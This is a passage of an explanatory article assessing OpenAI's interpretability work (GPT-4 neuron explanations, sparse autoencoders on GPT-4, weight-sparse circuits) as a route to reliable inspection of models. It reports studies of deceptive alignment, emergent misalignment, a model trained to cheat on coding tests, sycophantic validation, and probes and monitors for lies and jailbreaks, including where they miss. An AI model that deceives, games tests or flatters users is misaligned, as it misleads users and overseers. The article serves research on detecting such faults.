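# How close OpenAI's interpretability research is to reliable inspection of AI models

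## What reliable inspection would require, and the 2023 attempt to explain neurons with GPT-4

Interpretability is research that explains an AI model's behaviour by studying how it produces its outputs. The models discussed here are language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. Training adjusts billions of numbers in the model until its predictions are good. Developers don't write the rules the model follows, and although they can see every number, they have little idea what most of them do. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of the field that tries to reverse engineer the model's computation.

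OpenAI has published three main attempts at interpreting AI models: automatic explanations of single neurons in 2023, sparse autoencoders (which split a model's internal state into cleaner pieces) in 2024, and small models designed to have readable internal connections in 2025. How close does this work come to inspection that developers could rely on?

In April 2025 Dario Amodei, chief executive of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that Anthropic aimed to reach "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. OpenAI's record is evidence on whether that goal is realistic. In the long run, Amodei envisioned a "brain scan" for models, a checkup with a high probability of catching a wide range of faults, such as a tendency to deceive or a weakness in the safeguards. His forecast for very advanced AI was later than the 2027 goal. He would "bet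 strongly" on a reliable diagnostic tool within five to ten years, between 2030 and 2035.

Reliable inspection of a model means examining its internals and finding most of its serious problems, with known rates of misses and false alarms. This does not require a complete understanding of the model. A radiologist can find most tumours without being able to explain every cell in the liver, but the scan is reliable only if somebody has measured how often it misses a tumour and how often it flags a healthy patient.

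### Neurons, activations and superposition

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023) describe in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* how a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, processes each list. The list passes through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention component brings in information from other tokens, and then a bank of neurons does further calculation. Both add their results to the running list, which researchers call the residual stream. At the end, the model converts the list into probabilities for the next token.

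A neuron is a single unit in this network. For each token it takes a numerical value, called its activation, which is high when the neuron responds strongly and near zero when it does not. Early interpretability researchers hoped that each neuron would respond to one recognisable thing, and some do. But Amodei recalls that when Anthropic's researchers moved from image models to language models, the vast majority of neurons looked like an "incoherent pastiche" of different words and concepts. A neuron that responds to several unrelated things is called polysemantic.

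The leading explanation for why a single neuron responds to unrelated concepts is superposition, the hypothesis that networks store more concepts than they have neurons by overlapping them. Suppose a model has two neurons and three concepts to represent. It could represent cookery by activating the first neuron, Portugal by activating the second, and divorce by activating both. This saves a neuron, and it works as long as the concepts rarely come up together. But anyone who watches only the first neuron will find that it responds to both recipes and divorces, even though the two are unrelated.

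### Five tests for an inspection method

Superposition makes it hard to pass the first of five tests, coverage, which is the share of a model's computation that the explanations account for. Inspectors would miss a fault in the unexplained part. Amodei reported that Anthropic had found over 30 million features (internal patterns that match a concept) in Claude 3 Sonnet, a mid-sized commercial model, and thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more. If so, coverage would be around 3% or less.

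The explanations also have to be valid. A unit labeled "mentions of weapons" should activate when the text mentions weapons and not otherwise, and both conditions need checking.

Faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation matches what the model computes, is harder to establish. A neuron might respond exactly when the text mentions a date, while the model does its reasoning about dates elsewhere. Researchers usually test faithfulness by changing the neuron's value or removing the neuron (an ablation) and checking whether the output changes as the explanation predicts.

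A method that works on a small research model must also remain affordable on a frontier model, one of the most capable models of its time.

Finally, an inspection should find problems that nobody was looking for. Amodei describes an exercise in which one team planted a flaw in a model and several other teams, some using interpretability tools, worked out what it was. This is real evidence that the tools are useful, but those teams had been asked to find out what was wrong, whereas the developer of a new model does not know whether anything is wrong.

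### How GPT-4 explained the neurons of GPT-2

OpenAI made its first large attempt in May 2023, when GPT-4 was its newest model. Until then, people had worked out what neurons do by looking at them one at a time, which is impractical for a network with hundreds of thousands. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to explain the neurons of GPT-2 XL, a much older model with 1.5 billion parameters and 307,200 neurons, 6,400 in each of its 48 layers. The idea came from Nick Cammarata, who reassessed the study of neurons in 2026.

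The researchers first ran some 60,000 short excerpts of text, each 64 tokens long, through GPT-2 and recorded how strongly every neuron responded to every token. For each neuron they picked out the five excerpts with the highest activations. The procedure then had three steps:

1. GPT-4 received the five excerpts, with the neuron's activation beside each token, and wrote a short explanation of what the neuron responds to.
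2. GPT-4, in a fresh run, received only the explanation and some text, and predicted the neuron's activation on each token. The researchers called this simulation.
3. A program compared the predictions with the real activations and computed a score.

The third step took the method beyond labelling by giving every explanation a numerical score. The score is the Pearson correlation, a standard measure of how closely two lists of numbers rise and fall together. It is 1 when the lists match perfectly apart from scale, and about 0 when they are unrelated.

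One neuron the project found responds to words for moving on foot, according to *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (Pichat, Campoli and colleagues, 2024), which reused OpenAI's data. Suppose the explanation is "words for moving on foot" and the text is six words long. The numbers in this example are invented.

| | She | walked | home | and | then | danced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
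| GPT-4's prediction | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The real values average 3 and the predictions average 2. For each word, the real value's difference from 3 is multiplied by the prediction's difference from 2, and the six products add up to 60. The squared differences add up to 78 for the real values and 80 for the predictions, so the score is 60 divided by the square root of 78 × 80, or about 0.76. GPT-4 predicted "walked" correctly but underrated "danced", which lowered the score. If the explanation had been "words about houses", with a prediction of 10 for "home" and 0 elsewhere, the score would have been about −0.12. Doubling all the predictions would not change the score, because correlation doesn't depend on scale.

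In the real procedure, the program pooled all the tokens from about ten excerpts, five on which the neuron was most active and five chosen at random. Most neurons are inactive most of the time, so a few random excerpts alone might not activate the neuron at all.

Correlation was a cheap substitute for a better check. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, describe what the researchers treated as the gold standard, an ablation score. Here the experimenters overwrite the neuron's real activations inside GPT-2 with the simulated ones and measure how far the model's next-token probabilities move. They then repeat the measurement with the neuron frozen at its average value. The score is

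1 − (shift caused by the simulated values) ÷ (shift caused by the average value).

If freezing the neuron at a constant value changes the output by 0.10, and replacing its activations with the simulated values changes it by only 0.04, the explanation scores 0.6. A score of 0 means that the simulated values replace the neuron no better than a constant does. Running this test on every neuron took too much computation, but Bills and colleagues found that correlation tracked the test's scores reasonably well and that human raters preferred higher-scoring explanations.

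### What the scores showed

Most explanations were poor. OpenAI announced that over 1,000 neurons had explanations scoring at least 0.8, which *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) puts at 0.33% of the total. A separate count from Stanford came to about 1,700, or 0.6%. Pichat and colleagues give the average score as 0.15, and Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, found 0.160 in a sample of 400 neurons. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation that the predictions can account for, which is 64% for a score of 0.8 and about 2% for a score of 0.15.

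OpenAI said that most of the neurons that did score well were "not very interesting". The more interesting ones included a neuron for the word "had" in hypothetical statements, another for "together" when it follows "get", and one that responds when a sequence breaks its pattern, as in 1, 2, 3, 5. Such neurons were rare, and the project covered only GPT-2's neurons, not its attention components.

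Many neurons were hard to explain because they activate on "five or six different things" with no discernible pattern, project co-lead Jeff Wu told TechCrunch in an interview reproduced in Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Tool Attempts To Explain Language Models' Behaviors*. In other cases there was a pattern, but GPT-4 failed to find it. People wrote better explanations than GPT-4, but their scores were also low, so using human experts instead would not have fixed the method.

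Scores also fell as the model under study grew. OpenAI suggested that later layers may be harder to explain, and within GPT-2 XL the scores did drop with depth. The decline with model size was probably the worst result for anyone hoping to inspect frontier models, which are much larger than GPT-2 XL. The study also used an explainer far larger than its subject, which a developer inspecting its best model would not have. Atkinson and Feucht note an estimate of about 1.75 trillion parameters for GPT-4, which would make it more than a thousand times larger than GPT-2 XL.

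Explanations scored higher when GPT-4 had to think of possible counterexamples and revise its explanation after seeing how the neuron responded to them. Larger explainer models scored higher than smaller ones. Scores also rose when the subject model was trained with a different activation function, the simple formula that turns a neuron's input into its activation.

The biggest gain came from explaining combinations of neurons instead of single neurons. Leo Gao, one of the researchers, looked for weighted combinations that would be easier to explain. His procedure was to start with a random combination, have GPT-4 explain it, adjust the weights so that the combination fitted the explanation better, and repeat. Atkinson and Feucht report that in layer 10 of GPT-2 XL, the combinations reached an average score of 0.718, against 0.147 for the layer's ordinary neurons. This result would be expected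 under superposition, where readable concepts are spread across neurons. But it is weaker evidence than the scores suggest, because the search optimised the same score used to evaluate it, and a combination that is easy to describe may not be one that the model uses.

### What the method left out

The researchers acknowledged that GPT-4's explanations described which text makes a neuron respond, but not the mechanism that produces the response. A high-scoring explanation was therefore only correlated with the neuron's behavior on familiar text, and OpenAI warned that it could do very badly on other kinds of text. This is a weakness in a safety tool because the dangerous cases are likely to be unusual.

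The explanations also did not cover how a neuron affects the rest of the network. OpenAI's example was a neuron that activates on full stops. It might cause later layers to capitalise the next word, or it might add one to a count of sentences. The explanation "full stops" fits both. To find out which is right, a researcher would have to trace the circuit (the units and connections that carry out the behaviour), and the project had no method for doing so.

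The procedure also required a lot of computation. Lee and colleagues measured the original prompt at 2,338 tokens per neuron. At that length, GPT-4 had to read roughly 720 million tokens to explain all 307,200 neurons, not counting simulation, and the model being explained was already obsolete. Their shorter prompts cut the length by half or more without making the explanations worse, so some of this computation was avoidable.

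As for the fifth test, the work was meant to find hidden problems. The Decoder's *OpenAI tests whether GPT-4 can explain how AI works* quotes the paper on deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well under evaluation "but would pursue different goals during deployment". The researchers also recognized that an untrustworthy explainer could spoil an audit, and hoped that smaller, trusted models might do the explaining. But OpenAI wrote that there was still "a long way to go" before methods like this one could reveal dishonesty in a model.

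### Why a high score could mislead

A more serious flaw than the low scores was that an explanation could score highly despite being too broad. Gao had found a neuron that responds at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", and was the first on the team to notice that GPT-4's explanations tended to be too broad. A year later, *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024), an OpenAI paper that shares several authors with the first, explained that a description covering every "stop" scored highly for this neuron, although the neuron ignores most uses of the word.

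The cause is the choice of test text. Suppose that in the sentence "Don't stop at the bus stop", the neuron has an activation of 10 on the first "stop" and 0 everywhere else. The broad explanation predicts 10 on both, so the correlation is 0.63 and the mistake is visible. But the five top excerpts would all contain "don't stop" or "can't stop", where the broad explanation is right, and the five random ones would seldom contain "stop" at all. If one random excerpt in a thousand contains "stop" without "don't" or "can't" before it, the five have about a 0.5% chance of exposing the error.

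Gao and colleagues put this in terms of recall, the share of the neuron's responses that the explanation covers, and precision, the share of the explanation's predictions that come true. They wrote that the 2023 score depended too heavily on recall and that checking precision with GPT-4 as the simulator was extremely expensive. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, says several later scoring methods have the same problem because counterexamples drawn at random are a weak test of precision. Evaluations with human raters have often had a similar gap. According to *Beyond Top Activations* (2025), most check an explanation only against the inputs that activate the neuron most.

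By then Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), an outside team, had already tested the best explanations directly in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, the source of the Stanford count. They drew 300 explanations at random from those scoring at least 0.8. For each one they built sentences containing words that fit the explanation, and collected other sentences that activated the neuron. Precision was 0.64 and recall was 0.50. So when an explanation predicted a response, the neuron did not activate about a third of the time, and the explanations did not cover half of the neurons' actual responses. Random pairings of neurons and explanations scored zero on the combined measure, so the explanations did contain information. But among the 300, explanations with higher GPT-4 scores did not do better on these tests.

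Huang and colleagues then tested faithfulness. GPT-2 completes "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. If certain neurons represent the year, giving them the values they had on "The year after 2000 is" should make the model answer 2001. The team ran swaps like this on tasks involving numbers, verbs, times and places. Except on the number tasks, neurons chosen for their GPT-4 explanations had about as much effect as neurons chosen at random. Neurons chosen only because their activations matched the relevant words had a much larger effect.

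GPT-4's explanations may not be the only reason for this result. Huang and colleagues could not find any task on which changing a single neuron changed the model's behaviour in the expected way, so even a perfect description of one neuron might have failed. The apparent conflict with OpenAI's ablation check arises because the two tests measure different things. OpenAI tested whether simulated values could stand in for real ones on ordinary text, while Huang and colleagues tested what an inspector would want to know, which is whether the neuron carries the concept when the model has a task to do.

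More recent work has raised doubts about what the scores measure. In October 2026, Chen tested a rule on OpenAI's released data that ignores the explanation. It predicts activity throughout the first five excerpts in each file, which are the most active ones, and none in the rest. On 400 neurons, the rule scored 0.227, against GPT-4's 0.160. GPT-4 did not receive the excerpts in that order, so it could not have used the same rule, and Chen devised the rule after seeing the data. Still, a good part of any score on this benchmark can come from predicting which excerpts activate a neuron, without knowing which words matter. In the same study, a newer simulator scored 0.197 with GPT-4's explanations and only 0.017 when Chen shuffled them among neurons. The 2023 explanations were therefore informative, but much less so than one would expect from a score of 0.8.

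Automated explanation has improved since. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) extended the approach from neurons to millions of sparse autoencoder features, using scoring methods that need less compute. By then, OpenAI was training sparse autoencoders on GPT-4 itself.

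## 2024 and 2025: sparse autoencoders on GPT-4 and what they were used for

Leo Gao's search in 2023 had suggested that combinations of neurons are easier to explain than single ones. Researchers can find millions of such combinations with a sparse autoencoder, a separate and much simpler network trained on the activations of the model they want to study. Anthropic and others had already tried the technique on small language models, and OpenAI applied it to GPT-4 in June 2024.

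### How a sparse autoencoder works

The autoencoder's input, x, is the list of numbers in the residual stream at one layer, for one token. An encoder turns x into a much longer list, z, with one entry for each item in the autoencoder's dictionary. These items are called latents, and their entries in z are called activations. For any token, almost all the activations are zero, and a decoder approximately rebuilds x from the rest. Each latent has its own direction, a fixed pattern across the residual stream, and the decoder adds up the directions of the active latents in proportion to their activations. The difference between x and the rebuilt version is the reconstruction error, which training minimizes.

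In the earlier example, a model stored cookery, Portugal and divorce in two neurons. An autoencoder with three latents could give each concept its own latent, so that divorce no longer looked like a mixture of cookery and Portugal. A latent that matches a concept in this way counts as a feature. Training doesn't force latents to match concepts, but researchers hope they will, because an autoencoder that can use only a few latents at a time does best if each one is meaningful.

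Older autoencoders kept most latents at zero with an L1 penalty, which adds the sum of all the activations to the error that training tries to reduce. The trouble is that training can lower this sum by shrinking the useful activations as well as by switching off the useless ones, so the activations come out too small. Researchers also had to adjust the strength of the penalty by trial and error to get the number of active latents they wanted. Gao and colleagues replaced the penalty with a rule:

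z = TopK(W_enc(x − b_pre))

Here b_pre is a learned offset, and the matrix W_enc is used to compute a score for each latent. TopK keeps the k highest scores unchanged and sets the rest to zero. If four latents score 5, 0.3, 4 and 1, and k is 2, the result is 5, 0, 4 and 0. TopK gave lower reconstruction error than the L1 penalty for the same number of active latents, and the difference grew with the size of the autoencoder. One drawback is that TopK assigns as many latents to a full stop as to the most complicated word in the text.

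The other obstacle was dead latents, which stop activating during training. Without a remedy, up to 90% of the latents died. Gao and colleagues started the encoder as a mirror image of the decoder, so that each latent initially detected the same direction that it writes. They also added a second training goal that uses the dead latents to reconstruct whatever the live ones have missed, which pushes the dead latents to become active again. In the largest autoencoder, only 7% of the latents were dead.

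### GPT-4 in 16 million latents

That autoencoder had 16 million latents and trained on 40 billion tokens of GPT-4's activations. It covered one layer, five sixths of the way through the model. The text came in 64-token excerpts, which the researchers thought might be too short to show GPT-4's most interesting behaviour.

By training many autoencoders of different sizes, they found a formula for the reconstruction error, L, in terms of the number of latents, n, and the number active at once, k:

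L(n, k) = exp(α + β_k log k + β_n log n + γ log k log n) + exp(ζ + η log k)

The fitted values are α = −0.50, β_k = 0.26, β_n = −0.017, γ = −0.042, ζ = −1.32 and η = −0.085, with natural logarithms. Always guessing the average activation would give an error of 1, and a perfect reconstruction would give 0. For k = 32, the formula reduces to about 1.49 × n^(−0.163) + 0.20. The first term shrinks by roughly 11% each time the dictionary doubles in size, while the second is constant.

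| Latents (k = 32) | Removable error | Floor | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| 16 million | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 1 billion (extrapolated) | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 1 trillion (extrapolated) | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.22 |

The last two rows go far beyond anything the researchers trained, so they are only a rough guide. The floor is perhaps more worrying. Gao and colleagues had not expected one, and suggested that the activations might contain noise or some structure that this type of autoencoder can't capture. An inspector can ignore noise, but if the floor comes from structure, a bigger dictionary won't reveal it.

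Larger subject models also needed larger autoencoders to reach the same error, and each additional latent helped less than it did for smaller models. Scores for neuron explanations had declined with model size too.

### Why the same autoencoder scored 98.2% and 10%

A reconstruction can look accurate and still lose information the model uses. To test for this, the researchers replaced GPT-4's activations with the autoencoder's output, ran the rest of the model, and measured the language-model loss, which is lower when the model predicts text better.

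Researchers usually compared such results with zero-ablation, which sets every number in the residual stream at that layer to zero. On this measure, the autoencoder recovered 98.2% of the performance. But Gao and colleagues preferred to measure how much training compute a model would need to reach the same loss, which was 10% of GPT-4's.

Both figures can be right, as an example with invented losses shows. Suppose GPT-4's normal loss is 2.00, zeroing the layer raises it to 12.00, and the reconstruction raises it to 2.18. The reconstruction adds 0.18 to the loss and zeroing adds 10, so the reconstruction recovers 98.2%. But zeroing the residual stream destroys everything the earlier layers have computed, so almost any reconstruction looks good by comparison. Loss also falls slowly as training compute increases. If lowering the loss from 2.18 to 2.00 takes ten times the compute, the unrecovered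 1.8% is equivalent to losing nine tenths of the training compute.

This is the paper's most important result for anyone who wants to inspect models. The autoencoder dropped much of what separates GPT-4 from a considerably weaker model, and an inspector would want to look there first. The 10% figure refers to compute, so it does not mean that the autoencoder found 10% of GPT-4's concepts.

### Were the latents any good?

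The loss after substitution was one of four measures of quality. For the second, the researchers assembled 61 yes-or-no tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a text, and checked whether any single latent could predict the answers. The third was whether a simple pattern of tokens could describe when a latent activates. They scored each pattern on both precision and recall to avoid the mistake of the 2023 "don't stop" explanation. In one example, the pattern had a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.56, and in another it had 0.06 and 0.05. Finally, they removed latents one at a time and measured how widely the model's predictions shifted. In GPT-2 small, removing a latent affected the equivalent of 10–14% of the possible next tokens, against 60% for removing a single number from the residual stream, so the latents' effects were easier to identify.

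Larger autoencoders generally did better on all four measures. Allowing more active latents improved the second and fourth measures but made the token patterns worse. In another test, on GPT-2 small, the researchers replaced the latents' activations with values predicted from the explanations, to see how well the model would run using only what they could explain. The model did better than it would have with explanations of two-token sequences alone, but that is a weak baseline.

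In *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024), which accompanied the paper, OpenAI acknowledged that many features activated with "no clear pattern" and that there was no good way to check whether an interpretation was valid. A full map of a frontier model's concepts might take billions or trillions of features, about 60 to 60,000 times as many as OpenAI had trained. The autoencoder also covered only one point in the model and did not show how the model computes a feature or what later layers do with it.

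### A "toxic persona" in GPT-4o

In the meantime, OpenAI hoped to use features to monitor and steer its models. Its best-known attempt, described in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, June 2025), followed up on a finding by Jan Betley and colleagues. Betley's team had fine-tuned GPT-4o (given it a short extra round of training) on code with security holes, and the model started giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, which they called emergent misalignment. Wang and colleagues got the same effect with sets of 6,000 bad answers about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. For example, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for ten quick ways to make money.

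To see what had changed inside the model, the OpenAI team trained an autoencoder with 2.1 million latents on the middle layer of GPT-4o, with 64 active per token. They then compared the model before and after the bad training:

1. They ran both versions on 44 test prompts, ranked the latents by how much their average activation had risen, and kept the top 1,000.
2. They added each latent's direction to the original model's activations while it answered, which is called steering, and another model graded the answers for misalignment.
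3. They kept the ten latents with the strongest effect and read the texts that activated them.

Latent #10, named for its place in the ranking, had the strongest effect. It activated on quotations from morally dubious characters and on prompts that tell a chatbot to play a character without rules. Adding its direction made the original GPT-4o answer like a cartoon villain, and subtracting it made the misaligned models behave better. Several of the other nine latents were related to sarcasm. Wang and colleagues propose that GPT-4o learned many characters from its original training text, and that training on bad advice strengthens the characters who would give such advice, including the rest of their behaviour.

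The "toxic persona" latent also worked as a detector of misalignment. Among models fine-tuned on synthetic data, the increase in its activation separated all the misaligned models from the aligned ones, although the researchers had used some of the same models to rank the latents. More impressively, when they mixed good and bad training data, the latent's activation rose substantially with only 5% bad data, while the model's answers still scored 0% for misalignment. Misaligned answers appeared at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code. In another experiment, a GPT-4o model trained to cheat on programming tests scored 0% for misalignment on the main evaluation, yet the latent was more active than in a comparison model. Further tests showed that the model had become more deceptive.

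So a model's internals can show signs of trouble that a standard test of its behaviour misses. But the detector misses some cases too. Some models fine-tuned on ordinary human-written data also gave misaligned answers, often half-garbled, and latent #10 was not very active in these models. Wang and colleagues think this is a different phenomenon, and they may be right, but an inspector would want to catch it too.

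They also called their study "a relatively straightforward auditing scenario". They already knew what the misbehaviour was, a grader could easily spot it, and the fine-tuning was so brief and narrow that misalignment was likely to be among the largest changes in the model. To make the task harder, they repeated the ranking using only the fine-tuning data, without the test prompts. The toxic persona latent and three sarcasm latents still ranked in the top 100. They could not say how steering would single out the important latents if nobody knew which behaviour to grade.

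Other work supports the basic finding. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* examined the latents whose activation fell most after bad-advice training and found several related to a helpful assistant. *Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models* (2025), from researchers in an Anthropic fellowship programme, independently found similar features in Llama and Qwen. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) extracted the persona pattern before any bad training, which is better evidence that the pattern is a cause of the misalignment and not a by-product.

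### Tracing a bad answer to its latents

A developer can compare two versions of a model only if it has a clean version to compare with. The latents that change most between versions also do not necessarily cause the behaviour. In December 2025, Dupre la Tour and Mossing addressed both problems in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*. They took prompts that a single model sometimes answered well and sometimes badly, and estimated how much each latent contributed to the bad answer.

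The direct way would be to reset one latent at a time to its average and see how much less likely the bad answer becomes, but this takes a separate run for each of about 2 million latents. Their shortcut estimates all the effects at once:

δ = −(g · d) × ((a − ā) · d)

In this formula, d is the latent's direction, a is the model's activation on a token of the prompt, ā is the average activation over many prompts, and the gradient g is the rate at which the loss on the answer changes with the activation. The first factor is large if pushing the activation along the latent's direction makes the answer more likely, and the second is large if the activation lies unusually far in that direction. A latent scores high only if both factors are large. Dupre la Tour and Mossing then subtracted the score for the good answer from the score for the bad one. The method assumes that the loss changes linearly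 with the activation, so it can be badly off where the relationship is nonlinear.

The researchers tried the newer method on 35 pairs of answers from a model with emergent misalignment, and on 148 pairs from a model that sometimes endorsed users' beliefs when it shouldn't have. In both cases, its top 100 latents included more that could steer the behaviour than the older method's top 100. The same latent ranked first both times. It activated on angry political writing, and steering with it raised misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%. Nobody had expected the two faults to have a common source, so this was a new finding. But the method needs a collection of bad answers to start from, so it is a tool for diagnosing known faults.

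### Google DeepMind's negative results

Neither OpenAI study tested whether a simpler method would have detected the problem just as well. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, had published such a comparison in *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks*. They compared sparse autoencoders with a linear probe at detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts disguised with jailbreaks (tricks for getting past a model's safeguards). A researcher builds a probe without a dictionary, by collecting labelled examples and finding the single weighted sum of the model's activations that best separates harmful prompts from harmless ones.

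The team trained its detectors on 4,046 prompts to Gemma 2 9B, a small open model, and tested them on 3,850 prompts from other datasets with other jailbreaks. The linear probe did better than the autoencoder on this unfamiliar material. The team had expected the reverse, because a detector built from a few meaningful features should be less affected by accidents of the training data. The probe scored over 0.999, where the score is the chance that a random harmful prompt ranks above a random harmless one. Detectors using one latent could not fit the training data. Those using about 20 latents did well on familiar prompts but distinctly worse on new ones. Further training of the autoencoder on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

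This was partly because the autoencoder lost information. A linear probe trained on its reconstruction scored 0.04 to 0.05 lower on the unfamiliar prompts than one trained on the original activations. What an autoencoder fails to reconstruct can therefore include information that matters for safety, as the 10% figure for GPT-4 had suggested. After this and similar results elsewhere, the DeepMind team made fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) had compared the two approaches under difficult conditions, such as scarce or mislabelled data, and also found no consistent advantage for autoencoders.

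Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, objected that the experiment did not test the main claims made for autoencoders. He argued that even a perfect autoencoder might not produce detectors that work better on unfamiliar material, and that the experiment tested whether detectors generalise better when they depend on only a few concepts. One of the DeepMind researchers replied that the decision rested on many failures, and that it should not be so hard to find a use for autoencoders if they were as good as people had hoped.

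A related defence is that autoencoders shouldn't be used to detect known problems. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) accepts the negative results but argues that they concern only concepts researchers chose in advance. Unlike a probe, an autoencoder doesn't need labelled examples of a concept to find it. In a small example from the DeepMind team, one of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts turned out to respond to question marks, because only the harmless dataset contained questions. The researchers might never have noticed this flaw with probes alone.

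This seems to me the strongest case for the method, but simpler methods can work for discovery too. Kantamneni and colleagues found similar dataset flaws without an autoencoder. Marks, who helped run the planted-flaw exercise that Amodei described, said that simply searching the training data by meaning had been a good alternative there.

Autoencoders do sometimes outperform probes at detection. In October 2025, Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* described a filter for personal data in messages to the Japanese company's AI agents. For privacy reasons, the developers had to train it on synthetic messages. Detectors built on an autoencoder's latents generalized better to real messages than probes on raw activations did, and Rakuten deployed them. Goodfire has an interest in the result because it sells interpretability tools. A small fine-tuned language model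 also did as well or better on the same task.

### Tests in 2026

More recent comparisons mostly agree with DeepMind's. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) trained lie detectors on Gemma 2 27B and found no clear improvement from using latents, except in some tests where the lies overlapped with harmful requests. In *Train on prefill, monitor at decode* (November 2026), Mallagundla and Patel built monitors that label the topic of each token as a model writes. The monitors didn't need the autoencoder to be accurate, but it kept them small. On the larger of the two models tested, monitors that used a fixed set of latents had 1.4 to 3.6 million parameters, compared with 7.6 to 20.7 million for those without an autoencoder. That reduction is useful to a company that wants to monitor every response, but these monitors only sorted text into seven business topics, which is a long way from detecting deception.

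Two other studies raise doubts about what the latents represent. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) took latents that seemed to respond to reasoning and inserted a few words associated with them into text that contained no reasoning. This activated 45% to 90% of the latents, depending on the model and dataset. An inspector who relied on such a latent might be detecting words like "therefore" rather than reasoning.

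*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary autoencoders with versions whose directions or activation patterns were fixed at random or kept close to random. The restricted versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for the fully trained ones, and 0.69 against 0.72 when used as detectors. The restricted version that came closest to the fully trained ones on reconstruction could still learn to some extent, which weakens the comparison. But the results show that high scores on the standard tests don't prove that an autoencoder has found the concepts the model itself uses.

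The same team also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features to count how many each autoencoder recovered. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real models, three of the four designs found only 7–9% of the features, even though they explained about 71% of the variation in the data. The fourth, TopK, which OpenAI uses, found 43%. Nearly all the missed features were rare, so the autoencoders would probably also miss a dangerous tendency that seldom appears.

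## November 2025: models trained to have readable circuits

A sparse autoencoder describes a model only after training has finished, and it is hard to tell how much of the description comes from the model and how much from the autoencoder. In November 2025, Leo Gao and a new group of colleagues at OpenAI instead trained small language models to be easier to read (Gao, Rajaram et al., 2025, *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*).

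A weight is the strength of one connection inside a model, and a weight of zero means no connection. In an ordinary (dense) model, nearly all the weights are nonzero and each neuron connects to thousands of others. In a weight-sparse model, almost all the weights are zero. According to OpenAI's announcement, *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), each neuron then has only a few dozen connections. It can read from and write to only a few channels, the individual numbers that make up the residual stream. This makes it harder for training to spread a concept across many neurons and channels, as happens in superposition.

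### Training with most weights at zero

The models resembled GPT-2 and were trained on Python code generated by GPT-4 and GPT-4o. After each training step, the program kept the weights with the largest absolute values in each matrix and set the rest to zero. For example, if a matrix held the weights 0.9, −0.6, 0.2 and 0.1 and the limit was two, the last two would become zero. A later step could make a zeroed weight large enough to be kept.

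The researchers started with a dense model and gradually tightened the limit on nonzero weights over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero at the end. They also kept only the largest quarter of activations at each point in the network. They left one part dense, a table of how often each token follows each other token, because it is easy to understand and let the sparse weights be used for more difficult computations.

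Sparser models had simpler circuits but predicted text less well. Widening a model without adding nonzero weights improved both circuit simplicity and text prediction, which was the most encouraging result for scaling up the method.

### How pruning finds a circuit

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of Python. In one, the model has to remember whether a variable holds a set or a string, because Python adds to them with different commands. For each task they looked for the smallest part of the model that could still do it:

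1. They put an on/off switch on every node. A node is a neuron, a channel inside an attention component, or a point where a layer reads from or writes to one residual channel.
2. Switching a node off froze it at its average value over the training text.
3. An optimiser adjusted the switches to reduce the errors on the task and the number of nodes left on.
4. They kept the smallest circuit that reached a loss of 0.15. A circuit that gave the right answer a probability of 86% every time would have this loss.

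The researchers measured a circuit's readability mainly by counting its edges, meaning the nonzero weights between the remaining nodes. On average, the circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that predicted text equally well.

Each circuit was sufficient for its task, meaning it still worked with every other part of the model frozen at its average value. It was also necessary, because freezing only the circuit severely damaged performance.

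### The quotation-mark circuit

A small circuit may still be impossible to understand, so the researchers also read three circuits by hand, spending about a day on each. They picked tasks that looked simple. In the easiest task, the model has to close a Python string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The whole circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges.

Two neurons in the first layer matter here. One detects quotes and is positive on any opening quotation mark. The other classifies the type of quote and is positive on a double mark and negative on a single one.

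The circuit's final step is an attention head, which moves information from earlier tokens to the current one. Each earlier token has a key and a value, and the current token has a query. The head gives the most weight to the tokens whose keys best match the query, then outputs the weighted average of the values. In this circuit, the key comes from the quote detector, the value comes from the type classifier, and the query is always the same positive number.

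Suppose the code so far is `print("hello world`, and the query is 1. The numbers are invented.

| | `print` | `("` | `hello` | `world` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key (quote detector) | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Value (quote type) | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Share of attention | 0.2% | 99.3% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

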